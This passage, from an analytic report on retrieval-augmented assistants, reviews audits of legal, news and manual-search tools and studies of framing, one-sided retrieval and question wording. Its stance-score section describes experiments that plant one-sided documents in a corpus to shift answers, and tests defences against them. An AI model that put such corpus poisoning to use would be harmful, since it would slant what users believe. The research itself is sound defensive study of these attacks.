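Training the generator had similarly mixed results. Groundedness rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.80, while accuracy with the original retriever stayed about the same. The groundedness test supplied the right document with each question, so it left out cases in which the search failed. The judge was a Mistral model of the same size as the generator, which is also a Mistral model, so its judgments may not be reliable.

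A small generator can also fail to use good evidence correctly. A policy specialist who reviewed the system's comparison of Turkey's AI strategy with the EU's AI Act found that it opened by saying both sort AI systems into tiers of risk. The answer later correctly noted that Turkey's strategy doesn't mention such tiers.

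## Measured accuracy of deployed assistants

Outside auditors of a commercial assistant usually can't change one component at a time, as researchers who build their own assistant can. They type in questions, grade the answers and, if the product lists the documents it retrieved, use that list to work out what went wrong. Companies update their products often, so an audit describes a product only as it was when tested.

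### Legal research tools

Some legal publishers have promised that retrieval from their large, fixed collections of cases, statutes and commentary would eliminate invented answers. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They put 202 questions to each tool between March and May 2024, and had registered the questions beforehand so that they couldn't later keep only those the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

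The researchers graded every answer by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim, and incomplete if it was a refusal or left its key claims uncited. This standard is stricter than groundedness, because relying on an overruled case counts as a hallucination even if the text of the case supports the sentence. The table's last three columns give the share of each tool's hallucinated answers in which the researchers saw a given cause, and one answer could have several causes.

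| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor retrieval | Source didn't apply | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 23% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% | 34% | 49% |

Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the publisher's own lawyers, which explains why so many of its answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

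The causes of errors also differ between tools. Lexis+ AI more often retrieved the wrong document. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, a similar-sounding but unrelated legal term. Westlaw's tool often retrieved useful cases but misread them. In one answer, it said a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage described an announcement by the company being sued.

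Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave them more room for errors. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same error rate per word, about 26% of them would have contained an error. Length might therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools.

Some of Westlaw's errors were hard to check because the tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a filter meant to protect lawyers removes the citations they need to find out that a rule comes from an overruled case.

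All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without any documents. But GPT-4 also left fewer questions unanswered, and when the two Thomson Reuters tools answered, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4, so part of their advantage came from answering fewer questions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, but its instructions are secret, and the researchers told the plain GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led it to guess more.

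The questions were hard by design, so these rates don't estimate how often a lawyer would see an error in ordinary use. The rates are also old, as LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the tests. The study still refutes the advertising of the time, since a link to a real case doesn't guarantee that the case supports the answer.

### People working with an assistant

Grading single answers leaves out the user, who can rephrase a question or open the source. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, built an assistant and tested it together with its users. The assistant searched a 406-page flight manual, split into 2,497 passages, and gave the generator the five passages nearest to each question. The researchers randomly assigned 112 people to a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. Each person answered nine questions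 using the assistant, the manual or both, and earned a bonus for correct answers.

Without the manual, the models generally failed the questions, and retrieval raised accuracy at every size. People using the assistant scored significantly higher than the assistant did alone when it received each question once, word for word. People using the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models scored higher than those using the smallest, but the two larger models did not differ significantly. With fewer than 40 people per group and only nine questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The results still suggest that a person can make up for some of a smaller model's weaknesses, which matters to organisations that must run an assistant on their own computers to protect sensitive data.

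Most people began by pasting the question into the chat. If that failed, some split it into parts, and others found a relevant excerpt in the manual and gave it to the assistant. These people did by hand what query rewriting and better retrieval do automatically. But people relied on the assistant alone for 66% of the answers.

Participants did worst on a question about how long a plane takes to turn around at the standard rate. The assistant often gave the time for a full circle, although turning around takes only half a circle. The manual supported the assistant's statement, which was true but answered a different question. Many participants copied it, even when the text in front of them mentioned 360 degrees.

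Participants rated the smallest model almost as highly as the largest, at 7.0 and 7.7 on a combined scale, although those who used the smallest model gave fewer correct answers. Nobody had told them which of their answers were right, and users of real assistants seldom find out either. An operator who relies on satisfaction surveys could therefore miss a difference in accuracy.

The experiment provides good evidence that a person improves on the assistant's first answer. But it had no group that worked from the manual alone, so it can't show whether the assistant helped people do better than they would have with the manual and a search function.

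### Finding the source of a quotation

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a widely cited audit of assistants that search the live web. The audit tested only whether they could identify a source. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism copied excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked eight search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

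The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% incorrect, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. Broken links probably account for much of Grok 3's error rate, because 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages, and an answer could count as partially incorrect if it named the right article but gave the wrong URL.

Few of the tools indicated when they had failed to identify an article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free versions but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often.

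The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. The tools look especially poor by comparison, but the task suits a search engine that matches exact words. A tool could fail it and still answer questions about the same event correctly from other reports. The 60% figure therefore measures how badly the tools of early 2025 traced quotations, not the share of false answers to news questions.

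### News questions put to free assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, comes closer to ordinary use. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four assistants. They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025).

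Reviewers found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31%. This category covered citations that didn't support the claim, missing sources, and unverifiable claims about sources. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and 14% left out context that a reader would need.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
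|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the totals considerably. Without it, about 34% of answers would have had a significant issue and about 18% a significant sourcing issue.

The study doesn't separate retrieval errors from generation errors, and some of its examples could be either. Several assistants still named Francis as the current pope in late May, although he had died in April. Each could have taken his name from an old page or from its training data.

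Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible, which may have made sourcing worse. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from one of the station's satirical programmes as evidence and linked it to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. Gemini should have recognised the satire, but the instruction, which few users would give, may have led it to choose an unsuitable source over a better one from elsewhere.

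The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025. Among answers rated by the BBC, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still using the 45% figure at a United Nations event in July 2026. By then, the tested products were more than a year old.

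### Same-day news in February 2026

More recent models did far better on narrower questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with their providers' own web search from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, a language model wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles in six languages, 2,100 in total. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a place, date or number.

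The researchers also altered some of the English questions to include a subtle falsehood and asked each of four models 100 of them. The last two columns of the table cover that test.

| Model | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
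| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | – | – |

The ordinary questions were easier when they came with a list of possible answers. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions both ways, and average accuracy was 87% with the lists and about 71% without them. Removing the lists lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini. Real users don't supply possible answers, so the figures without the lists are the better guide to accuracy in normal use.

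The false-premise test may have been too harsh. One article gave an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question credited the estimate to the Heritage Foundation, and choosing "53%" counted as an error. A model answering in free text could have given the figure and corrected the attribution. It is still a bad sign that GPT-5 accepted the falsehood 64% of the time.

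Magesh and colleagues found that the legal tools were instead most accurate on questions with false premises. The scoring partly explains the contrast, because it counted a refusal to answer such a question as correct if the tool mentioned finding no relevant sources. The false premises in the legal questions were also less subtle than a single changed name in a news story.

#### Where the errors came from

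Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 errors on the ordinary questions by cause. In 38.8% of them, the assistant had failed to find relevant content. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Misreading the correct source caused 3.3% of the errors, and overriding the retrieved evidence with the model's own reasoning or beliefs caused 8.2%.

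These proportions are approximate, because all three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The generator can also contribute to a retrieval failure, since the model may write the search queries and choose which pages to use. But the contrast with Westlaw's tool, where reasoning errors contributed to 61% of hallucinations, is large enough to be informative. An assistant with the right news article can copy the date or number from it, while a legal assistant with the right case still has to distinguish what the court decided from what one side argued.

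Some answers marked wrong may have been true. One BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language pages put the share at 10% to 12%. An assistant that gave the English figure was marked wrong, although its answer matched its source and may have been true under another definition. These mismatches were especially common in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The researchers sent all queries from servers in the United States, so the assistants may have retrieved more English pages than they would for a user in India.

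#### The same models with search switched off

The study also repeated the US and Canadian questions with web search disabled. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most, with errors rising from 0.8 to 12.2 a day out of 25 questions. GPT-5's fell the least, by 31 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that retrieval improves answers about recent events, because the models and questions stayed the same. Even without search, the models could answer some questions correctly about news that broke after training ended. A random guess is right 20% of the time, and many articles reported new developments in stories already in the models' training data, which let the models rule out some of the options. In Hindi, search added as little as 15 points, partly because it often led to the wrong source.

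Search can also change how sure an answer sounds. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 11,000 real search queries, with and without web search. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text without search and 1.5% with it. In Google's AI Overviews, which run on a different model, they made up 1.0%. Words that express certainty declined less. The change may be justified, because an assistant with good evidence should hedge less, but the comparison of wording didn't test whether the more confident answers were more accurate.

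### Why the figures differ so much

An auditor can get a high or a low error rate from the same assistants by choosing different questions. In the EBU and BBC study, 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" The World Cup question has a short, settled answer, while the trade war question calls for judgement about a story that was changing daily, and careful journalists might disagree about how much context a fair answer needs.

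The definition of an error matters just as much. Counting minor issues too would raise the EBU and BBC study's headline figure from 45% to 81%, and counting only significant accuracy problems would lower it to 20%. Some audits grade sentences instead of whole answers. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of four AI search engines by Liu and colleagues, in which citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements. That result isn't comparable with the EBU and BBC figure.

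Access to publishers' pages also varied. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, but lifted the blocks while they gathered answers, so the assistants had better access to that material than usual. The Tow Center left publishers' blocks in place and expected a tool to decline when it couldn't reach an article. A block matters less when other outlets report the same facts. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC but correctly answered 90.4% of questions drawn from BBC articles.

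The studies also tested different versions of the assistants. The broadcasters tested free products because most people use those. Suzgun and colleagues accessed the models through developer APIs and stated the date in each question, which an ordinary user wouldn't do. The gap between the 2025 and 2026 results therefore reflects both real progress and easier test conditions, and no audit has put the same questions to both generations of assistants.

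None of these audits measured how well people do on the same questions. Suzgun and colleagues wanted a human comparison but couldn't arrange one quickly enough for same-day news. Without that comparison, we can't tell from an error rate whether an assistant is better or worse than what its user would otherwise do. A lawyer with an hour to read the cases would probably beat a tool that hallucinates in a third of its answers. Someone who would otherwise only glance at a headline might learn more from an imperfect assistant, provided they check anything important, but few people seem to check. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people who saw a Google AI Overview clicked on one of its cited sources in only 1% of visits.

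## Framing: how the balance of retrieved text becomes the slant of an answer

An answer can be accurate, grounded and correctly cited but still give its reader a lopsided view through what communication researchers call framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) brought the scattered uses of the word together into one definition. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Readers are more likely to notice, understand and remember salient information. A writer can make a point salient by placing it prominently, linking it to a familiar symbol or repeating it. The GroupQA experiments showed that repetition also sways language models.

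What a text leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman's example comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first had a guaranteed result, and the second was a gamble with the same average result. Of those told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% of those told that 400 people would die under it. A fact-checker would pass both descriptions because they fit the same outcome.

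A text can be slanted without any of its sentences being false, and correcting it then means adding what is missing rather than changing what is there. Groundedness checks examine an answer claim by claim, so they don't detect this kind of slant.

### One question, two true answers

Suppose a town closed its High Street to cars for a six-month trial, and a resident asks the council's assistant whether the closure should become permanent. The corpus contains these passages, all of them true:

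| In favour | Against |
|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide on the street fell by 20%. | Takings fell at 14 of the 40 shops. |
| Traffic injuries fell from nine to three. | Bus journeys across town took six minutes longer. |
| The number of people on foot rose by 12%. | Disabled drivers lost all the parking bays near the pharmacy. |

If the search returns only the passages in the left column, the assistant might answer that there is a good case for keeping the closure, because the street became cleaner, safer and busier. If it returns only those in the right column, the assistant might find a good case for reopening the street, because many shops lost money, buses slowed down and disabled drivers can no longer park near the pharmacy. Every claim in both answers is accurate and supported by the passages. In Entman's terms, the first answer defines the problem as traffic and the second as access.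 A resident who reads only the first answer has no reason to suspect that the parking bays are an issue.

The retrieved text can favor one side without anyone intending it. The similarity formula has no term for stance, so the search may return mostly one side's documents because that side wrote more of them or happened to use words closer to the question.

### The stance-score experiment

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, measured how far one-sided documents can move an assistant's answers. They used 210 questions on 42 contested topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control over the counter. For each topic, the corpus included human-written arguments from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates. The researchers then added two to seven short documents per topic, all supporting the same side, which a language model had written from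 genuine arguments. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and, after settling their disagreements, judged that the sources supported every one they checked.

Claude Opus 4.8 read the top five passages for each question and wrote a short answer. GPT-5 mini then labelled the answer as for, against or neutral. The stance score is the average of these labels:

*s* = (1/*n*) × Σ *v*(*a*)

Here *n* is the number of valid answers, and *v*(*a*) is +1 for an answer in favour, −1 for one against and 0 for a neutral one. The average leaves out refusals, answers that a content filter blocked and answers whose label the software couldn't read. A score of +1 means every answer was in favour. A score of 0 could mean that every answer was neutral or that half were for and half against. The score therefore describes the slant of a whole set of answers and can't show whether any single one was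 fair.

The first column of this table gives the added documents' average share of a topic's for-and-against documents.

| Share of added documents | Score with documents added in favour | Score with documents added against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

With 209 valid answers, a score of +0.373 means that 78 more answers were in favour than against. Before anyone added documents, the score was +0.043, or nine more in favour. The largest additions raised the score by 0.330 in one case and lowered it by 0.368 in the other.

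That starting point matters most in the top row. Yang and colleagues count a slant as detectable if the score's 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and both scores at 6.4% meet that test. But the interval for documents in favour, +0.014 to +0.215, includes the original score of +0.043, while the interval for documents against, −0.234 to −0.019, excludes it. So the effect of such a small addition is clear only for documents against. The comparison is also slightly inexact, because the answers from the unaltered corpus came from an earlier run, and the researchers have no record of the exact model version used in that run.

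The search over-represented the added documents. At the highest level, they made up 18.9% of the for-and-against documents, but 35% of the passages that reached the model when they argued in favour and 28% when they argued against. One possible reason is that each was an argument of 45 to 82 words on exactly the topic of the question.

The scores of four other models, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot, moved in the same directions. They ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 with documents in favour and from −0.095 to −0.424 with documents against. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored −0.095 with documents against, and the other three all scored below −0.3.

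The prompt probably enlarged these effects because it required the model to use only the retrieved documents and never to refuse or call the documents insufficient. With those instructions, the model can't add the missing side from its training and can hardly warn the reader that the sources are thin. Many real assistants are also instructed to answer only from the retrieved passages, but a sensible operator would let them say when the passages are insufficient.

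The evidence that the labels are accurate is also weak. GPT-5 mini's labels matched the reference labels on 45 of 50 answers, but another model drafted those reference labels and an author then reviewed them. All 50 answers came from the unaltered corpus, so the check doesn't measure how accurately GPT-5 mini labels answers slanted by one-sided documents.

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, found similar shifts with arguments written by people, using a prompt that didn't restrict models to those arguments. They tested nine models on issues from ProCon, making each choose between two positions. Without any arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal in 100% of trials when it read only arguments for removal, and opposed it in 97.2% when it read only arguments against. Adding a single opposing argument sometimes had a large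 effect. Llama 3.1 405B took a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, every time it read only arguments against the law. Adding one argument in favour reduced the share of negative answers to 6.7%.

Retrieved text can also lead a model to take a position when it would otherwise abstain. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of trials without arguments, but almost never refused once the prompt contained arguments, even evenly balanced ones. The forced choice makes such swings look larger than they would in ordinary use, where a model could describe both positions. Each of the five models that took the full test also kept its original position on some issues even when all the arguments opposed it.

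### An instruction or a better mix of passages

Yang and colleagues tested two remedies for the slant. In the first, they told the model that the documents might be unbalanced and instructed it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. In the second, they used a small classifier to label the top 20 search results as for, against or neutral, and software then chose two passages for, two against and one neutral. If one kind was missing, the software looked further down the results, as far as rank 50.

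| Added documents | No remedy | Instruction only | Balanced passages only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| In favour, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Against, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

The instruction alone brought the score closer to zero by 0.019 to 0.130, and the balanced passages alone by 0.186 to 0.287. Together they left almost no slant. The instruction is weak because it can't supply missing arguments. An assistant given only the left column of the High Street table can't weigh the loss of the parking bays, even when instructed to be fair.

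Balancing works by making sure the model also receives passages from the other side. It doesn't need to identify the added documents, and on average about one of them still reached the model. Choosing passages that differ from one another, a common way to avoid redundant results, was less reliable. When the added documents argued against, this method left a score of −0.148, even though it let through slightly fewer of them than balancing did. When they argued in favour, the two methods did not clearly differ. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) explains why varied wording is a poor guide to varied opinion. Opposing texts can have similar embeddings, like the earlier sentences that allow and forbid caravans, so a method that penalises similarity may drop one of them.

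The balancing depends on accurate labels. The classifier labelled 90.5% of the added documents correctly, and most of its mistakes confused one side with the other. On a question about electronic voting machines, two passages defended the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier mistook their hostile tone for opposition to the machines and labelled both "against". The model therefore received four passages in favour, none against and one neutral. Four of the five were added documents, compared with three when no remedy was used.

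The remedies did no visible harm when nobody had tampered with the corpus. GPT-5.4 rated the answers' coverage of relevant arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with both remedies and 4.0 without them, and its accuracy ratings barely changed. Two human raters also preferred the coverage with both remedies, by a smaller margin.

### Research articles on COVID-19 treatments

Academic articles can be slanted sources too. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and others followed mainstream medical standards. The researchers used words that tend to occur together in the same articles to identify several "dimensions" of discourse, each with two poles. Articles at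 one pole of the first dimension endorsed disputed treatments, while those at the other discussed the pandemic's effects on mental health.

Four older models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then answered 36 questions with and without retrieved text. The researchers controlled which discourse each model read by filtering out passages that were not from the pole matching the question. They then compared embeddings of the answers with embeddings of the articles from that pole. With an ordinary prompt, retrieval raised the average similarity from 0.80 to 0.87 for disputed treatments and from 0.73 to 0.83 for mental health. For articles on research ethics, it stayed at 0.78.

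This is weak evidence of slant, because an answer can resemble a passage without taking the same position. Any assistant that uses its passages will write text that resembles them, and an answer that rejected hydroxychloroquine would share much of its vocabulary with an article that praised it. The study is also inconsistent about which differences under the ordinary prompt are statistically significant.

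A second prompt described the discourse and told the model to reflect it. In one example, Gemini was asked under each prompt, without any retrieved text, about hydroxychloroquine combined with the antibiotic azithromycin. It rejected the treatment under the ordinary prompt, but under the second it wrote that the treatment "has shown promise". An operator's instructions can apparently reverse an answer on a settled medical question without any change to the corpus.

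### Equal numbers when the evidence is lopsided

Yang and colleagues chose questions that have no widely accepted answer. Their rule of picking two passages for and two against could mislead readers on a question that has one. Suppose 40 trials have tested a useless cold medicine, each with a 5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. On average, two of them will have found one. The rule would set those two trials beside two of the 38 that found nothing, and the reader would conclude that the research is evenly split. The software also searches down to rank 50 for whichever side is missing, which makes it more likely to include the minority.

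Journalists call this problem false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines it as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. It often comes from the good habit of giving both sides a hearing, which suits matters of opinion but misleads on verifiable facts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists false balance as a slanting technique that favours the fringe view.

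In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested language models on health questions that have accepted answers, such as whether duct tape removes warts. On neutrally worded questions about general health, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 88.9% of the time without documents, 98.2% with one correct document and 37.7% with one wrong document from the web. With a wrong document that a language model had written from scratch, it was right only 4.4% of the time. Wrong documents had less effect on questions about COVID-19 treatments, perhaps because developers had trained their models harder against COVID-19 misinformation. On those questions, a wrong document from the web lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 86.3% to 70.3%.

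Amirshahi and colleagues also put correct and wrong documents in the same prompt. They conclude that models can stay accurate when correct evidence is present, and that the order of a pair makes little difference. This gives some support to balancing even on settled questions, since it can help an assistant whose search would otherwise return only wrong documents. But if the search would have returned only correct ones, accuracy is already close to its maximum, so balancing adds a wrong document and can improve almost nothing. The test recorded only which side an answer took, so an answer that gave half its space to the duct-tape theory would still pass if it reached the right conclusion.

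On some settled questions, models avoid false balance without retrieved text. With no arguments in the prompt, all five models in Triedman and Shmatikov's full test took the same side on climate change in every trial. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, asked three small models about climate change, vaccines and evolution without retrieved text. The models showed no general drift into false balance, even when the user sounded sceptical, although one model's rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened. Balanced passages could therefore introduce a false balance that the model would not have produced alone.

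### When balance is fair

Equal numbers of passages for each side are fairest when a question depends on values and informed people disagree. For example, a resident asking whether cleaner air is worth the loss of some parking bays deserves the best case for each answer. But whether takings fell at 14 shops is a question of fact, and a passage that denies the fall should get space only if it has evidence. Most policy questions involve both facts and values, so a good answer has to settle the facts by the weight of the evidence and then set out the disagreement about what to do.

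For questions about what people think, Agrawal and colleagues argue that retrieval should instead reproduce the spread of opinion in the corpus. If 80% of a hotel's reviewers like the pool, the system should retrieve about four favourable reviews for every unfavourable one, rather than two of each. But a corpus may be a poor sample of the public. People with complaints may write more reviews, and if someone has planted one-sided documents, as Yang and colleagues did, a proportional selection will reproduce their slant. Retrieving equal numbers from each side protects against that kind of manipulation but overrepresents small minorities, so an operator has to decide which error is more likely.

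Neither method measures the strength of the evidence on a factual question, because counting documents ignores their quality. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used a language model to extract opinions from papers on high-temperature superconductivity, whose mechanism physicists still dispute. Accounting for each paper's methods and citations changed how well supported the rival explanations appeared. The study acknowledges that citations don't always indicate which view is correct either. For most operators, a recent systematic review in the corpus will be a better guide than any count.

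Someone also has to decide which questions are contested. ProCon lists climate change among its debates, and Yang and colleagues labelled every question in their prompt "a contested public-policy question". When a question is about settled science, that label already frames it for the assistant as open to dispute.

Opposing sides can also share a frame. Before the 1991 Gulf War, according to Entman, American news coverage presented a choice between going to war soon and trying sanctions first, with war likely later, and hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A stance classifier could have found as many stories for an early war as against it and rated the coverage perfectly balanced. In the same way, the two passages against the High Street closure might both be about shop takings, and the resident would not learn about the parking bays. An operator who wants fair answers therefore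 needs to check which considerations the passages cover as well as how many passages fall on each side.

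## The wording of the question: how users select their own evidence

Two people can ask an assistant about the same thing and get opposite impressions because one asked why it is safe and the other asked why it is dangerous. The wording can affect retrieval, because a different query has a different embedding and may return different passages. It can also affect generation, because the model's input includes the question along with the passages, and the answer may rest on the question's assumptions.

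### One pair of questions

Suppose a council has replaced the traffic lights on Mill Lane with a zebra crossing. One resident asks, "Why is the crossing safe?", which has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Another asks, "Why is the crossing dangerous?", which has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The corpus holds two relevant passages:

| Passage | Embedding | Score for "safe" | Score for "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
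| The council has recorded no injuries at the crossing since it opened. | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| In a survey, one driver in ten failed to stop for people waiting to cross. | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.94 |

If the assistant inserts only the top passage, the first resident reads about the injury record and the second about the drivers. Each has selected half the evidence without knowing the other half exists.

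If the assistant inserts both passages, the two residents' prompts differ only in the question. "Why is the crossing dangerous?" presupposes that it is dangerous. Because the question is part of the context, it makes a list of dangers a more probable answer, and the model may report the survey and leave out the injury record. If the wording also keeps the injury record from being retrieved, the model has no passage that contradicts the presupposition.

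### Search results that follow the asker

Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested retrieval alone, with no model writing answers. Their corpus held about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left- and right-leaning sources on each story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions, each about the same aspect of the same story. In one pair, about whether a higher US minimum wage is fair, the left-leaning question mentioned people lifted out of poverty and the right-leaning one mentioned lost jobs.

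They measured the political lean of the first ten results:

lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

All six retrievers, including BM25, returned more right-leaning results for the right-leaning questions. The average gap in lean within a pair was 0.023 to 0.045, depending on the retriever. Swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so the gap amounts to one such swap in every four to nine pairs, which is a small effect on a balanced corpus. Some of the gap may also reflect correct retrieval, since an article about job losses is more relevant to a question about job losses.

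The gap remained about as large after the researchers controlled for words typical of each side, so those words don't seem to explain it. Real questions from two political forums on Reddit showed the same tendency, although liberals and conservatives there also asked about different subjects.

The same study found a clearer harm in health questions. The retriever had to find the doctor's reply to each patient's question among 112,165 replies. When software rewrote 4,999 of the questions with features of African American Language, an English dialect, the mean reciprocal rank of the right reply fell by 0.023 to 0.051. A fall of 0.05 is equivalent to the right reply dropping from first place to second for one question in ten. The rewritten questions asked for the same information, so no difference in what the user needed justifies the worse results.

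But the rewriting was clumsy. One question became "how might can that renal functions be monitored", and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors probably exaggerate the effect of dialect. The gap was larger for most retrievers on patients' own questions, but those patients also had different medical complaints.

### Different answers from the same evidence

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested the effect of wording without retrieval. They gave eight models the same clinical trial abstracts for both questions in a pair, such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" Another model then judged whether each answer reported a higher, lower or unchanged outcome with the treatment, or was uncertain. The two answers agreed in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice.

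Opposed wording added about four points of disagreement to the 24 points that appeared when the wording stayed the same. This modest effect grew when a simulated patient kept pressing the same view over several turns. Answers to opposed questions cited nearly the same mix of trials as answers to repeated questions, so a reader who compared only the citations would not notice that the conclusions differed.

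#### A wrong presumption and a wrong document

In their study of health questions, Amirshahi and colleagues also varied what the user presumed. In some prompts, the user said a doctor had recommended a treatment and asked how it works. In others, the user doubted that a treatment works: "I've heard that Dupixent can treat eczema. I don't believe that. Right?" This presumption is wrong, because Dupixent does treat eczema. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 reached the right conclusion on 27 general health questions.

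| Document in the prompt | Right presumption | Neutral question | Wrong presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| One correct document | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| One wrong document from the web | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |

Without documents, a wrong presumption in the question lowered accuracy by 22 points compared with a neutral question, but the test had so few questions that this was a difference of six answers. Adding one correct document reduced the loss to about five points. A wrong document lowered accuracy far more than a wrong presumption did, and a correct presumption in the question only partly offset the document's effect.

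The study's figures include exceptions to its conclusion that right presumptions always help most and wrong ones least. On questions about COVID-19 treatments, GPT-5 with a correct document answered correctly 95.8% of the time when the user's presumption was wrong and 86.0% when the presumption was right.

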